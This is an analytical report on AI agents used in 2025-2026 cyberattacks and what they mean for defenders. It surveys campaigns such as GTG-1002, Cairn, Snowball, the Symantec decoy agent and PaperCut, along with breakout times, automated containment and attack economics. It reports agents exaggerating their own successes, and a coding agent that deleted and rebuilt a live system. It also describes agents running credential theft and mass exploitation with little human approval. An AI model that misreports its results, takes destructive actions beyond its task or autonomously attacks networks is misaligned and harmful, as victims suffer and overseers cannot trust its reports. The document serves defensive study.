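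The results of the campaign are less certain than its length. The transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of credentials and a healthcare organisation's account data, but the claim that it reached millions of patient records comes from the agent's own reports. Infosecurity Magazine points out that Malbear did not make clear in its post whether it checked these claims with any victim, what data left the network, or whether the attacker breached all 13 hosted organisations.

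### Orders with no end date: the Symantec agent

Symantec's decoy AI service captured an agent's complete instructions in the summer of 2026, and they contain the most open-ended objective in the record. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026), the agent was to look for new targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and credentials, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It was allowed to take up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone, which would take about eleven and a half days at ten seconds a step.

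The operators named no victims, and their instructions set no end point for the work. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they also told the agent to reinfect systems it had already compromised. Some of its tools searched for more leaked keys and unprotected models, so that each break-in could help supply the inference for the next. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec's view that the design was meant to be self-sustaining.

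But this evidence concerns what somebody wanted an agent to do. The decoy did not execute the attacker's tools, and Symantec published no count of victims, although TechRadar's summary says the agent deployed miners and stole credentials. A day after the first request, another arrived from a different address. It contained a hidden script for installing mining software, apparently written for servers that handle camera footage. The second request makes it likely that the operators were serious, but it doesn't show that the agent could keep going for even a hundred steps, let alone 100,000.

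### What "fully autonomous" means in Google's reports

In September 2026 Google reported no fully autonomous attack pipelines. In November it reported one, exploit_agent, the framework described earlier that turns software patches into attacks. The reports most likely differ because Google found a server running such a framework, not because it loosened its definition.

"Fully" covers the stretch from the patch to the launch of the attack, when no person approves or corrects anything. It doesn't cover the framework author's earlier decisions about what kind of software to attack and how to order the stages. It also doesn't cover what an intruder has to do after a break-in, such as deciding which victims are worth more time, staying hidden for months or turning access into money.

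Other investigators use different criteria. Unit 42 had already called the Hermes workflow end-to-end in July, and the recovered session did run from choosing a flaw to attempting attacks without further instructions. Google may have been referring only to what its own analysts had seen, or it may not have counted a run in which every attack failed. GTG-1002 would not qualify as Google uses the term, because operators approved the step from reconnaissance to attack.

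### Whether any agent held a strategic-level objective

The table sorts the cases by the levels of objective defined earlier. The two Cairn campaigns have separate rows because their operators wanted different things.

| Case | Level and objective given to the agent | Duration | What people decided | Results | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Tasks within an operation against a named organisation | Sessions over several days | Targets, start of attack, use of credentials, data to take | A handful of confirmed intrusions among about 30 targets | Anthropic's records of Claude use |
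| Hermes and DeepSeek | Operation: find and exploit vulnerable servers | One recovered session | The initial task, and all the manual attacks | No break-in by the agent | A server the agent exposed |
| Cairn, online shops | Operation: run code on a shop's website | About 23 hours per success, some tasks over five days | Type of victim, purpose, preferred methods | Over 100 reported break-ins, four acknowledged by companies | Exposed control panels |
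| Cairn, espionage | Operation: a one-line goal for one domain | 20 minutes to over 50 hours | Targets, choice of model, some advance intelligence | Access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations | Unit 42's analysis of the attackers' Cairn activity |
| Snowball | Successive operations inside one provider's network | Over two weeks, more than 70 sessions | Network range, exclusions, next objective | Stolen credentials in transcripts, larger claims unverified | An exposed working directory |
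| Symantec agent | One operation, repeated against any victim | Up to 100,000 steps permitted | The whole scheme, in advance | None observed | Instructions sent to a decoy |
| exploit_agent | Operation: turn a patch into an attack | One patch at a time | Type of software, order of stages | Attacks launched without human involvement | A server Google found |

None of these cases shows an agent holding a strategic-level objective. If the operators of GTG-1002 or the Cairn campaigns had disappeared, the current runs would have stopped at an approval point or finished, and no agent would have picked the next organisation to target. Snowball's agent would have completed its current objective, then either waited for another or kept collecting points in the same network.

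The Symantec agent is harder to classify. In principle, its instructions would let it keep choosing victims without its operators for as long as it could find a model to run on. Like a worm, though, it would do much the same thing to each victim, although it plans each infection very well. If mining stopped being profitable, an agent told to make money could switch to extortion or sell its access, but this one is instructed to mine.

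In the Hermes session, the agent made a small-scale choice of the type that a strategic aim would require. It compared the prospects of two lines of attack and dropped the less promising one. But it compared them by the number of installations and the popularity of the attack code, and the record contains no purpose that would make one victim more valuable than another. Evidence of a strategic aim would have to show the agent choosing between victims according to such a purpose. For example, an agent might leave a half-finished break-in at a ministry because the ministry's law firm was more likely to have the documents it was looking for.

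Agents may be able to choose targets themselves, and operators may have had no need to find out. Typing a domain name takes a few seconds and settles much of what matters in an operation, so an attacker who knows which organisations are interesting gains little by letting an agent choose. Delegating the choice becomes attractive only when there are too many possible victims to list, or when the operator doesn't know enough to choose between them. The online-shop campaign and the Symantec agent both seem closer to the first situation.

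### How far to trust the record

Much of what investigators know about results comes from the agents' own logs, and GTG-1002 showed that these logs can be wrong. When most attempts fail, even a low rate of false claims can noticeably inflate the count of successes. If Cairn's agents wrongly claimed success at 2 per cent of the roughly 1,100 shops they failed to breach, about 22 of the reported break-ins would be false. Companies have publicly acknowledged four break-ins. The true number is surely much higher, because few victims have a reason to answer a reporter, but "over 100" is best treated as an estimate. Claims about what an agent took from a network need more caution than claims that it got in.

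The companies that publish these reports also profit from concern about AI attacks. Palo Alto Networks follows Unit 42's analysis of Hermes with a list of its own products that protect against it, and Anthropic uses its report on GTG-1002 to argue that defenders need Claude. Companies also benefit from being the first to report a new kind of attack. Biometric Update's *Agentic ransomware attacks show LLM 'narrating its own intent the entire way'* covers the security company Sysdig's claim to have found the first documented case of ransomware run from end to end by an agent. The article adds that this agent needs no instruction to attack. Sysdig's evidence included explanatory notes in the attack code, which language models habitually write. Such notes can show that a model wrote the code, but not who ordered the attack.

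Still, the details in these reports often weaken the claims in their headlines. Unit 42 states plainly that its autonomous attacker did not break into anything, and Anthropic volunteered that its model had made up results. Neither disclosure helps to sell anything, so it seems reasonable to believe the reports' accounts of what happened in a session while discounting words such as "unprecedented".

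The record could exaggerate how far attackers in general have stepped back from supervising their agents, because it includes only campaigns that came to light. Investigators learned about Hermes, the online-shop campaign and Snowball through servers left open, and about the Symantec agent because its operators sent their instructions to a decoy. People who let agents run unattended are probably more likely to make such mistakes, and in the Hermes case the agent made the mistake itself. Suppose that half of all campaigns are closely supervised and half barely supervised, and that a server is exposed in 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. Barely supervised campaigns would then make up 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or about 83 per cent, of those that come to light.

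It could also understate what the best attackers can do, if careless attackers tend to be less skilled. A competent intelligence service that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no logs with Anthropic and might leave no open directory. Investigators would have to rely on evidence from the victim's side, where it is much harder to tell who made a decision. In December 2026 Microsoft described an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker diagnosed a blocked connection and found a way around it within minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked the attack to an AI framework through a web address the attacker had contacted, and took the quick workaround as a strong sign of AI assistance. But Microsoft concluded that the evidence did not establish complete autonomy. It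 had also seen similar patterns in seven other intrusions, but could not confirm that the same framework was behind them or that they belonged to one campaign.

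## The assumption that attacks move at human pace

In most of the recorded campaigns, an operator spent a few minutes on an instruction and the agents then worked for hours. A hospital that plans around the operator's pace is therefore timing the wrong part of the attack. Its plan rests on three premises:

1. Attackers have to read what they find, decide what to do next, type commands and sleep.
2. This spaces out their actions, so getting from the first computer to anything valuable takes a roughly known time.
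3. A defender who detects the intrusion and responds within that time can stop it.

The defence works if *d* + *w* + *r* < *b*, where *d* is the time until software raises an alert, *w* the time until somebody has judged it, *r* the time it takes to disconnect the machine, and *b* the intruder's breakout time. Security teams have automated much of the detection and the response. According to *BlueSTAR* (2026), a proposal for defending networks with AI agents, people still judge which alerts are real and choose the remedy, which worked while attacks moved at human speed. The time spent on human judgement, *w*, is therefore the term most likely to make the defence too slow.

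Several ordinary security practices depend on the assumption that attacks move at human pace. Analysts triage alerts by apparent seriousness and leave the minor ones until morning. Many organisations let only a few managers disconnect an important server, and those managers work office hours, so the night analyst has to phone one of them. Hospitals often install software updates once a month, after testing them, assuming that attackers also need time to work out what an update repairs. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) describes the "1-10-60" rule, a popular target that gives defenders one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to remedy it.

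### Forty intrusions and four analysts

Suppose the company that watches the hospital's network at night has four analysts, who each need 30 minutes per alert. Together they clear eight alerts an hour. If 40 intrusions begin at the same moment, the team needs five hours to handle them all. If every intruder needs two hours to reach its target, the team stops 16 of them and is too late for the other 24.

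Thirty minutes is not pessimistic. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports simulated attacks in which triage took 10 to 30 minutes and containment another 30 to 120, with an AI assistant helping the defenders. If analysts also spend an hour containing each intrusion, the last of the 40 waits 15 hours.

Queues also form before a team reaches its limit. If alerts arrive at random and some take much longer than others, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of under 3 minutes when four alerts arrive per hour. At seven per hour, still below the team's capacity of eight, the average wait is about 44 minutes.

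The company can serve dozens of hospitals with four analysts because its customers rarely have emergencies on the same night. A criminal group of ten people could not work inside 40 networks at once, but an operator can start 40 agents as easily as one. Hospitals that share an analyst would then compete for that analyst's time.

False alarms also take up defenders' time. Help Net Security reports that hundreds of supposed attack programs that did not work appeared online after the developers of PHP, a programming language widely used for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026. Language models had apparently written many of the programs, and defenders had to check each one.

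### How fast intruders move

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that the average breakout time in criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. The company describes this as a 65 per cent increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. A team that kept to the 1-10-60 rule would finish its investigation 18 minutes before the average intruder moved to a second machine, but would finish the remedy 42 minutes after that move.

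Other parts of an intrusion have different timescales. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, gives figures for 2025, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites older ones from Unit 42. GreyNoise, which records attacks through sensors across the internet, timed how long one attacker's agents took to gain domain administrator rights, which give control of all the Windows machines in an organisation's network.

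| What is timed | Time | Which cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | Criminal intrusions, 2025 | CrowdStrike |
| Passing a compromised machine to a second group | 22 seconds (median), down from over 8 hours in 2022 | Investigations, 2025 | Mandiant |
| First access to domain administrator | 5 to 144 minutes | 12 victims of one campaign, 2026 | GreyNoise |
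| First access to the start of data theft | Under 4 minutes | One intrusion, 2025 | CrowdStrike |
| Data theft | About 2 days on average, down from 9 in 2021 | Unit 42's cases, 2024 | *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* |
| Dwell time | 14 days (median), up from 11 in 2024 | All investigations, 2025 | Mandiant |
| Dwell time of spies | 122 days (median) | Espionage cases, 2025 | Mandiant |

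AI agents probably explain little of the acceleration up to 2025. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches, and it blames human and systemic failures for the vast majority of successful intrusions. The 22-second hand-off comes from a change in how criminals organise themselves. The group that breaks in used to sell its access on an underground market, but now often installs its partner's software during the initial break-in. Human pace was already a poor assumption for some criminal attacks, even without AI agents.

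Measurements of agents themselves began to appear in 2026, and they are less systematic. Nicole (2026), in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, quotes Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of intelligence, on an agent that issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or one about every three seconds. A script could issue commands faster than that, but Meyers said his team watched this agent learn as it went. He also said that CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 attackers using agents in 30 days, more than in the whole previous year. (He was speaking at his company's own conference, in coverage that it sponsored.)

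*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a study of incidents and evaluations, points out that nobody has a comparable human-paced baseline or a common measure of tempo for attack and defence. The incidents show that agents can act quickly, but not how much faster they are than a good human team with good scripts.

### A six-hour campaign and the PaperCut attacks

In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated a suspected criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. Help Net Security reports in *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* that the attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses, repaired faults in their own process and switched between internet addresses without help.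 They obtained thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations, and their traffic appeared to come from a legitimate business because it was sent from the first victim's cloud account.

An attacker who starts a six-hour attack at 11 p.m. could finish by 5 a.m., before any of the victims' managers arrive at work.

The PaperCut attacks provide a more detailed record. PaperCut makes software for managing printers, and many of its customers are schools. On 27 August 2026 it published an advisory about two flaws that together allowed an outsider to run commands on a customer's server. GreyNoise traced what an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, did with this advisory, using OpenAI's Codex as a scaffold for a DeepSeek model:

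| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates a workspace and downloads the software from before and after the patch |
| 15:54 | Comparison of the two versions and development of the attack are under way |
| 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 21:00 | Domain administrator rights there |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Hundreds of agents start the main campaign and break into 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
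| 09:30 | 78 organisations compromised, 8 of them with domain administrator rights |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The campaign took about 49 hours and reached 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. At one American high school, the attacker went from first access to domain administrator in seven minutes, less than the ten minutes the 1-10-60 rule allows for investigating an alert.

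The 26 seconds are the least informative number here, although they attracted attention. By then the attacker had a tested exploit and a list of targets, and an ordinary script could have sent the exploit to those targets just as quickly. AI's role is clearer from the four hours between an empty workspace and a working attack. It is also clearer from an entry for the following afternoon, when the attacker's system found a bug in its own process, repaired it automatically and went on collecting passwords.

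GreyNoise's record also contains long pauses, and most seem to come from the person in charge. Four days passed between the advisory and the first work on an attack, so any customer who installed the patch in that time was safe from this attacker. Another eleven and a half hours passed between the success in Australia and the main campaign. After the break-ins, the attacker left many victims alone for days, which GreyNoise attributes to inaction rather than any technical obstacle. When GreyNoise last observed the attacker, they had domain administrator rights at only 12 organisations, about 3 per cent of those identified.

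Speed caused trouble for the attacker too. The target list excluded 28 countries, including Russia, China and South Africa, but at least 20 of the 440 compromised installations were in excluded countries. GreyNoise does not know why. The attacker used a free database to match internet addresses to countries, and errors in it may explain some cases. An operator who noticed the first mistake would have had little time to prevent the next.

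### From patch to attack

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and software such as exploit_agent can already turn a patch into an attack. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told the Australian magazine Information Age that a patch is public as soon as it is released but protects only those who have installed it.

CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that, for attacks with a published working demonstration, 88 per cent of the exploitation it saw in the first half of the year took place within 48 hours of publication. If the hospital installed updates on one fixed day each month and demonstrations appeared on random days, it would have about a 7 per cent chance (2/30) of patching within those 48 hours, and would wait 15 days on average.

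The 88 per cent figure covers only flaws that attackers chose to exploit and that had a public demonstration, so it does not mean attackers exploit most new flaws within two days. Much of the early activity is harmless or tentative. On 29 April 2026 a researcher published a demonstration of a Linux flaw, and CrowdStrike found that about 94 per cent of the events in the first 24 hours were people testing the public code. But a group linked to Belarus was using the flaw in just over 20 hours.

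Another case shows how such speed can overload the queue. In December 2025, developers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, and released patches the same day. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that working attack code appeared the next day and that two groups linked to China were attacking within 24 hours. CrowdStrike's threat hunters followed up more than 800 leads at over 80 victims in four days. The four analysts in the example would have needed 100 hours without a break to follow up 800 leads, slightly longer than CrowdStrike's four days.

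No patching schedule protects against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, Google counted an average of at least 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, so most of the increase comes from a single month. The count also doesn't show who or what found the flaws. The increase could have come from a sudden improvement in AI-assisted discovery or from a few busy groups.

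CrowdStrike says that the time from disclosure to exploitation was already shrinking before the most capable AI models arrived, and expects those models to shrink it further.

### Agents that wait

Median dwell time rose in 2025 while breakout time fell. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage groups and to North Koreans who take remote jobs under false identities, both of whom want to stay inside a network as long as possible. Attacks using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on equipment where ordinary security software cannot run, lasted 393 days on average.

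Waiting this long used to require an organisation. People had to keep track of which machines were still open, check on them, and explain to superiors why nothing had happened for three months. An agent's scaffold can keep the same list in a file and run the model once a day to check the machines. If each check uses 20,000 tokens, 122 days of waiting takes about 2.4 million tokens. Help Net Security reports that underground shops charge $0.10 to $25 per million tokens for stolen access to models, so the wait would cost between about 25 cents and $61. An operator could afford to have agents wait in a thousand networks, most of which will never be useful.

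An attack can evade defences by being slow as well as by being fast. Detection software often counts events within a period, such as failed logins in an hour, and an agent can spread the same attempts over a month. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Under that policy, the evidence of the original break-in would already be gone in more than half of Mandiant's espionage cases. A hospital that has lost those logs can't reconstruct how the intruder got in, and may leave the same way open.

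Waiting is risky for an attacker even when an agent costs little to run. Administrators change passwords, replace old servers and repair the flaw that the agent was saving for later, and each day brings another chance of discovery. The long dwell times on record come from human groups, and no recorded campaign shows an agent staying hidden for months. Agents' low running cost makes it reasonable to expect them to wait that long, but investigators have not yet observed it.

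### What still slows an attack down

Worms have always copied themselves quickly, and in 2003 Slammer left no one time to read an alert. But an intruder who wanted something specific in a particular network still had to look around and choose a route. Triage and telephone calls were meant to interrupt that slower work. Agents can now do some of it in minutes, as they did in the high school.

Agents often take much longer on unfamiliar targets. The Cairn agents needed about 23 hours for a successful break-in, and the fastest model in AISI's hardest range took a median of 15.4 hours. In the *Automation-Exploit* (2026) experiments, a multi-agent system spent 793 minutes, or 77 per cent of its total running time, on reconnaissance and gathering files, and 205 minutes on attacking. The system had to extract information from one open port after another and interpret it. Slowing reconnaissance,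 for example by hiding systems that do not need to face the internet, therefore targets the longest part of the attack.

Rate limits also impose delay. In May 2026 an intruder used a company's cloud account to send nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes before the provider throttled the traffic, SiliconANGLE reports. The limit then restricted the intruder's use of the models whether or not anyone had read an alert, though it did not prevent the intrusion.

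Fear of detection has slowed human intruders more than any technical limit has. Google judges that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", which suggests that agents still face this problem. TechRadar reports that Google expects stealthy espionage groups to use such systems selectively, because their tools are noisy and they invent details. A spy who needs one ministry's papers cannot switch to another victim if the agent is detected.

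Criminals can accept a lower success rate if they attack more organisations. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age that wider reach will probably make up for any fall in success rates. To illustrate, a careful group that attacks 20 organisations and succeeds at half gets into 10, while a noisy one that attacks 1,000 and succeeds at 3 per cent gets into 30. Noise also matters only if somebody reacts before the attack is finished. An agent that finishes in seven minutes can leave plenty of traces if the analyst needs thirty to respond. Noisy attacks are therefore much easier to stop for organisations that respond quickly than for those that respond slowly, such as a regional hospital at night.

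### Why continuous activity is a weak sign of an agent

Round-the-clock activity may be only weak evidence that an intruder is an AI agent. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists about detecting AI systems outside human control, lists continuous activity at an inhuman pace as a possible trace but gives it a low value because it is easy to mimic.

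Timing identifies agents better when they have a reason to be fast. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes a test that visitors pass by proving they are capable agents. Nearly all agent sessions met the limit of 16 seconds per round, while no human was expected to finish in less than about 80 seconds, though the human times were simulated. An intruder has a reason to be slow, and a few lines in its scaffold can add random pauses and restrict its work to the victim's office hours.

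Continuous activity also has many innocent explanations. Backup programs, monitoring tools and a company's own AI agents run all night, and CrowdStrike's threat hunters now get 2.5 times as many leads from the activity of AI agents as from human activity. If 400 legitimate accounts and one hostile agent are active at all hours on the hospital's network, only about one in 401 alerts for such activity will be right. A human group can also cover the night by working in shifts. Conversely, in the PaperCut record, agents did most of the work but the campaign still paused overnight.

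### Containment that does not wait for a person

The most obvious alternative to relying on the assumption is to take *w* out of the inequality. The hospital sets up software to disconnect any billing office computer that starts connecting to servers it has never used before. The software acts within seconds, and an analyst reviews the decision afterwards. Mandiant advises stopping an intrusion while it affects a single machine, and treating even routine malware alerts as urgent because another group may be about to take over the intrusion. Following this advice by hand lengthens the queue, and nobody can read an alert and act on it within 22 seconds.

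Some containment measures, such as dividing the network or having administrator rights expire after an hour, don't depend on an alert and work against an attacker of any speed. GreyNoise reports that a Cloudflare web firewall defeated the PaperCut attacker in at least one case.

Partial automation may not be enough. In some attacks simulated in *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, software that isolated machines and blocked addresses cut the average response time from 8 hours to 90 minutes, which is still three times the average breakout time. AI can also speed up the analysis after a breach. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, Hugging Face reported that language models cut the work of reconstructing its July breach from days to hours, but the attackers had already got in by then.

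Automated containment can do harm. Suppose the hospital has 2,000 machines and the rule wrongly disconnects one in a thousand each day. That makes two mistakes a day, or 730 a year, perhaps in a year with only one real intrusion. A clerk loses half an hour when the rule disconnects a billing computer, but disconnecting the system that sends blood results to the wards could injure a patient.

The hospital should disconnect a machine automatically when *P* × *H* > (1 − *P*) × *C*, or *P* > *C*/(*C* + *H*), where *P* is the probability that the alert is real, *H* is the harm that disconnecting would prevent and *C* is the cost of disconnecting a healthy machine. If *H* is $500,000 and *C* is $50 for the billing computer, a probability of 0.01 per cent is enough. If *H* is the same but *C* is $50,000 for the laboratory system, the probability has to exceed about 9 per cent. For machines that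 keep patients alive, the hospital may reasonably decide that no alert justifies disconnecting them without a person's approval.

Giving the decision to an AI agent with wide powers adds another risk, because it may choose a remedy nobody expected. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A response system is safer if it can choose only from a short list of reversible actions, such as disconnecting a machine or suspending an account.

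An attacker who learns the rules could also imitate an intrusion on hundreds of machines, making the hospital shut down its own network without encrypting any files. A limit on how many machines the software may disconnect in an hour prevents this, but a fast intruder could use up the limit on decoys and then move freely. If clinical machines are exempt, an intruder can hide on them, so the hospital needs to separate them from the rest of the network beforehand. The hospital still needs the night analyst, mostly to decide which machines to reconnect. In the billing office, a half-hour delay in that decision does little harm.

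## The assumption that skilled attackers are scarce

The regional hospital's plan also assumes that skilled intruders are too scarce to target the hospital. It therefore prepares for crude attacks that reach everybody, and does not expect anyone to spend a week studying its network.

### Why careful attackers ignore most organisations

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out the economics behind this assumption in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). He wanted to explain why only a small fraction of the internet's nearly two billion users seemed to come to harm each year, even though many didn't take basic precautions. Some attacks, such as spam, cost almost the same however many people they reach. Others, such as an email written after researching the recipient, take effort for each victim. An attacker who makes that effort reaches far fewer people,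 so each victim has to be visibly worth more than average, and few people are. Herley notes that fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) uses the same reasoning to challenge the traditional threat model, in which one defender faces one attacker who keeps trying until something works. That defender has to block every possible attack. But most users can't be facing such an attacker, because there aren't enough attackers. Users would outnumber even two million attackers a thousand to one.

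For an attacker who wants money, Herley's condition is that the average gain exceeds the cost. If an attempt costs *C*, succeeds with probability *p* and yields *V* when it does, it pays when *p* × *V* > *C*, so a victim has to be worth more than *C*/*p*. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. (A spy service doesn't need to make a profit, but it has a limited number of people too.)

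An attacker whose attempts are expensive also needs a good way of picking victims. Suppose that one organisation in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker can afford 20 attempts per success. Herley shows that the attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among organisations worth attacking as among the rest. By the figures he cites, a positive mammogram is about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. If each attempt cost a fiftieth as much, the attacker could afford 1,000 per success, and a sign 10 times as common among worthwhile victims would be enough.

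Agents can make targeted attacks much cheaper per victim, but not as cheap as spam. Each victim still needs its own inference, so the total cost rises in proportion to the number of victims.

### Fifty dollars per break-in

In the Cairn campaign against online shops, agents tried more than 1,200 websites and reported breaking into more than 100. According to The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, Fagerland estimated that the models cost about $5,000. That is about $4 per website tried and $50 per reported break-in. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) gives NorForge's average as about $5 per task, including tasks that failed or ended early.

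At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, paying a skilled person for the 23 hours of an average successful break-in would cost $1,380 before counting any failed attempts, about 28 times the agents' price. If people also succeeded once in twelve attempts and spent as long on each failure, each successful break-in would cost $16,560. An expert might well be faster than the agents, but would have to succeed on the first attempt within 50 minutes to match their price.

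Controlled tests show an even wider gap. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap that changes everything for business* (2026) reports a joint study by the security companies Wiz and Irregular, in which agents solved offensive challenges for under $50 of model use. The companies estimate that people would typically have charged close to $100,000 for the same work. But the human price depends heavily on how it is calculated. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* lists a bounty of only $3,000 for one flaw that the agents found for less than a dollar. The agents also performed worse and cost 2 to 2.5 times as much when they had a broad scope. An agent with a strategic aim has a broader scope than the agents had in any of these tests.

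Low costs also let attackers who use agents persist where a person would probably give up. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes a campaign Amazon discovered against universities in East Asia. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours on a single server and failed. They then collected about 80 usernames from staff directories and research papers and tried more than 30,000 logins over six hours, which also failed. Finally, they found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging application, and within about 11 minutes of exploring it they could write files to its server. A person paid $60 an hour would have cost over $1,300 before reaching that application.

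### What the $50 leaves out

The estimate covers only the use of models, and even that is rough. Báo Gia Lai reports that NorForge had no actual usage data to calculate from. Several other costs are missing:

- The operator's own time, and the servers. NorForge linked 14 Cairn control panels to this group, and somebody had to set them up.
- False claims of success, which raise the cost of each real break-in.
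- Losses from carelessness. The exposed panels contained passwords and access keys, and a scanner confirmed that 11 per cent of the secrets it found were valid, so other criminals could have used them. According to *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts*, the controls for stopping and redirecting the agents were visible as well, though nobody tested whether they worked for outsiders.
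- Everything that happens after the break-in, including selling what the agents stole and avoiding arrest.

Suppose the operator worked 60 hours at $60 an hour, spent $400 on servers, and a fifth of the break-ins were false. The total would then be $9,000 for 80 real break-ins, or about $113 each. That is more than double the earlier price but still far below the human one, and only costs after the break-in could make the two equal.

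### Many persistent attackers at once

Cheaper attempts mean more of them, which seems bound to favour attackers. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, shows that the effect depends on how many independent defences stand in the way. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, starts with *n* defences, each of which fails against a given attempt with probability *p*. An attempt has to get past all of them, so the chance of at least one breach in *N* independent attempts is

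*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ.

If each of *n* defences fails with probability *p*, an attacker needs roughly *N* = *L*/*p*ⁿ attempts to reach a small probability *L* of a breach, so the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of defences. In Lohn's example, ten defences that each fail 43 per cent of the time keep the chance of a breach at 0.1 per cent against five attempts. By the same formula, 25 such defences would keep it at that level against a million attempts. Three would let through about 8 per cent of attempts, which is close to the success rate of Cairn's agents against online shops.

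A defender can also rely on delay. If defenders discover intruders at a constant rate *λ*, and each defence takes a time *τ* to overcome, a campaign gets past *n* defences unnoticed with probability e^(−*λτn*). Speeding up both sides equally leaves this probability unchanged, although faster attackers can make more attempts. The defender is much worse off if only the attacker speeds up. With ten defences and *λτ* = 1, an attacker who becomes twice as fast raises the chance of getting through unnoticed from 0.0045 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Without the speedup, the attacker would need about 150 times as many attempts to gain as much.

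Lohn's last model fits persistent agents best, because its attackers learn. Once an attacker has broken a defence, it stays broken for that attacker until the defender discovers the campaign and repairs everything. If defenders detect each attempt with probability *d*, the chance of at least one undetected success among *N* attackers is

*L* = 1 − (1 − (1 − *d*)^(*n*(1−*p*)/*p*))ᴺ.

Lohn derives a rule of thumb for hard defences and weak detection: to keep a breach unlikely, *nd*/*p* − ln *N* must exceed 1, usually by a few. The number of attackers, *N*, affects the result only through its logarithm. With *p* and *d* both at 5 per cent, 15 defences (*n*) keep the chance of any breach below 5 per cent against 100,000 attackers. Doubling the number of defences cuts that chance to about one in 100 million.

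In this model, one attacker who returns 1,000 times after being discovered counts the same as 1,000 attackers. The table applies Lohn's formula with the same 5 per cent values. It also gives the average cost of a success, assuming that each campaign costs $4 with agents or $1,380 by hand and that agents and people are equally likely to succeed.

| Defences | Chance that one campaign succeeds | At least one success in 100 campaigns | At least one success in 1,000 campaigns | Cost per success, agents | Cost per success, by hand |
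|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77% | 54% | Over 99.9% | $520 | $180,000 |
| 10 | 0.006% | 0.6% | 6% | $68,000 | $24 million |
| 15 | 0.00004% | 0.004% | 0.04% | $8.9 million | $3.1 billion |

A hospital with five defences would have about a 2 per cent chance of being breached over three careful human campaigns. It would probably be breached if an attacker ran a thousand campaigns with agents, which would cost about $4,000. For an organisation with 15 defences, the risk would be nearly the same in both cases.

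Real defences are less independent than those in Lohn's model, since one administrator's stolen password may get an intruder past five of them. Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, but agents working for one operator can share everything. Other simplifications favour the attacker. Copies of the same AI model tend to fail at the same things, so a thousand campaigns by them amount to fewer than a thousand independent ones. Lohn's model also ignores that a repair made after one intrusion may block the next attacker. Lohn offers the model as a starting point for debate, and the dollar figures in the table are equally tentative. Extra layers of defence should still give an exponential advantage as long as they are at least partly independent.

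### When somebody else pays for the model

An attempt on an ordinary website with a cheap model costs $4. A median run on AISI's hardest range used 73.1 million tokens, which would cost about $1,800 at $25 per million. Weak models may also be useless against a larger network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compared two models as attackers. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 20 of 30 targets in an undefended 30-machine network, while the smaller alias2-mini captured nothing in any of the eight scenarios.

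Attackers can avoid this expense by stealing access to models. Mandiant responded to several cases in 2026 in which intruders broke into a company's cloud account and ran models at the company's expense. Help Net Security reports that the fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases before anyone stopped the abuse. $100,000 pays for 25,000 attempts at $4 each, about 20 times the number in the whole campaign against online shops.

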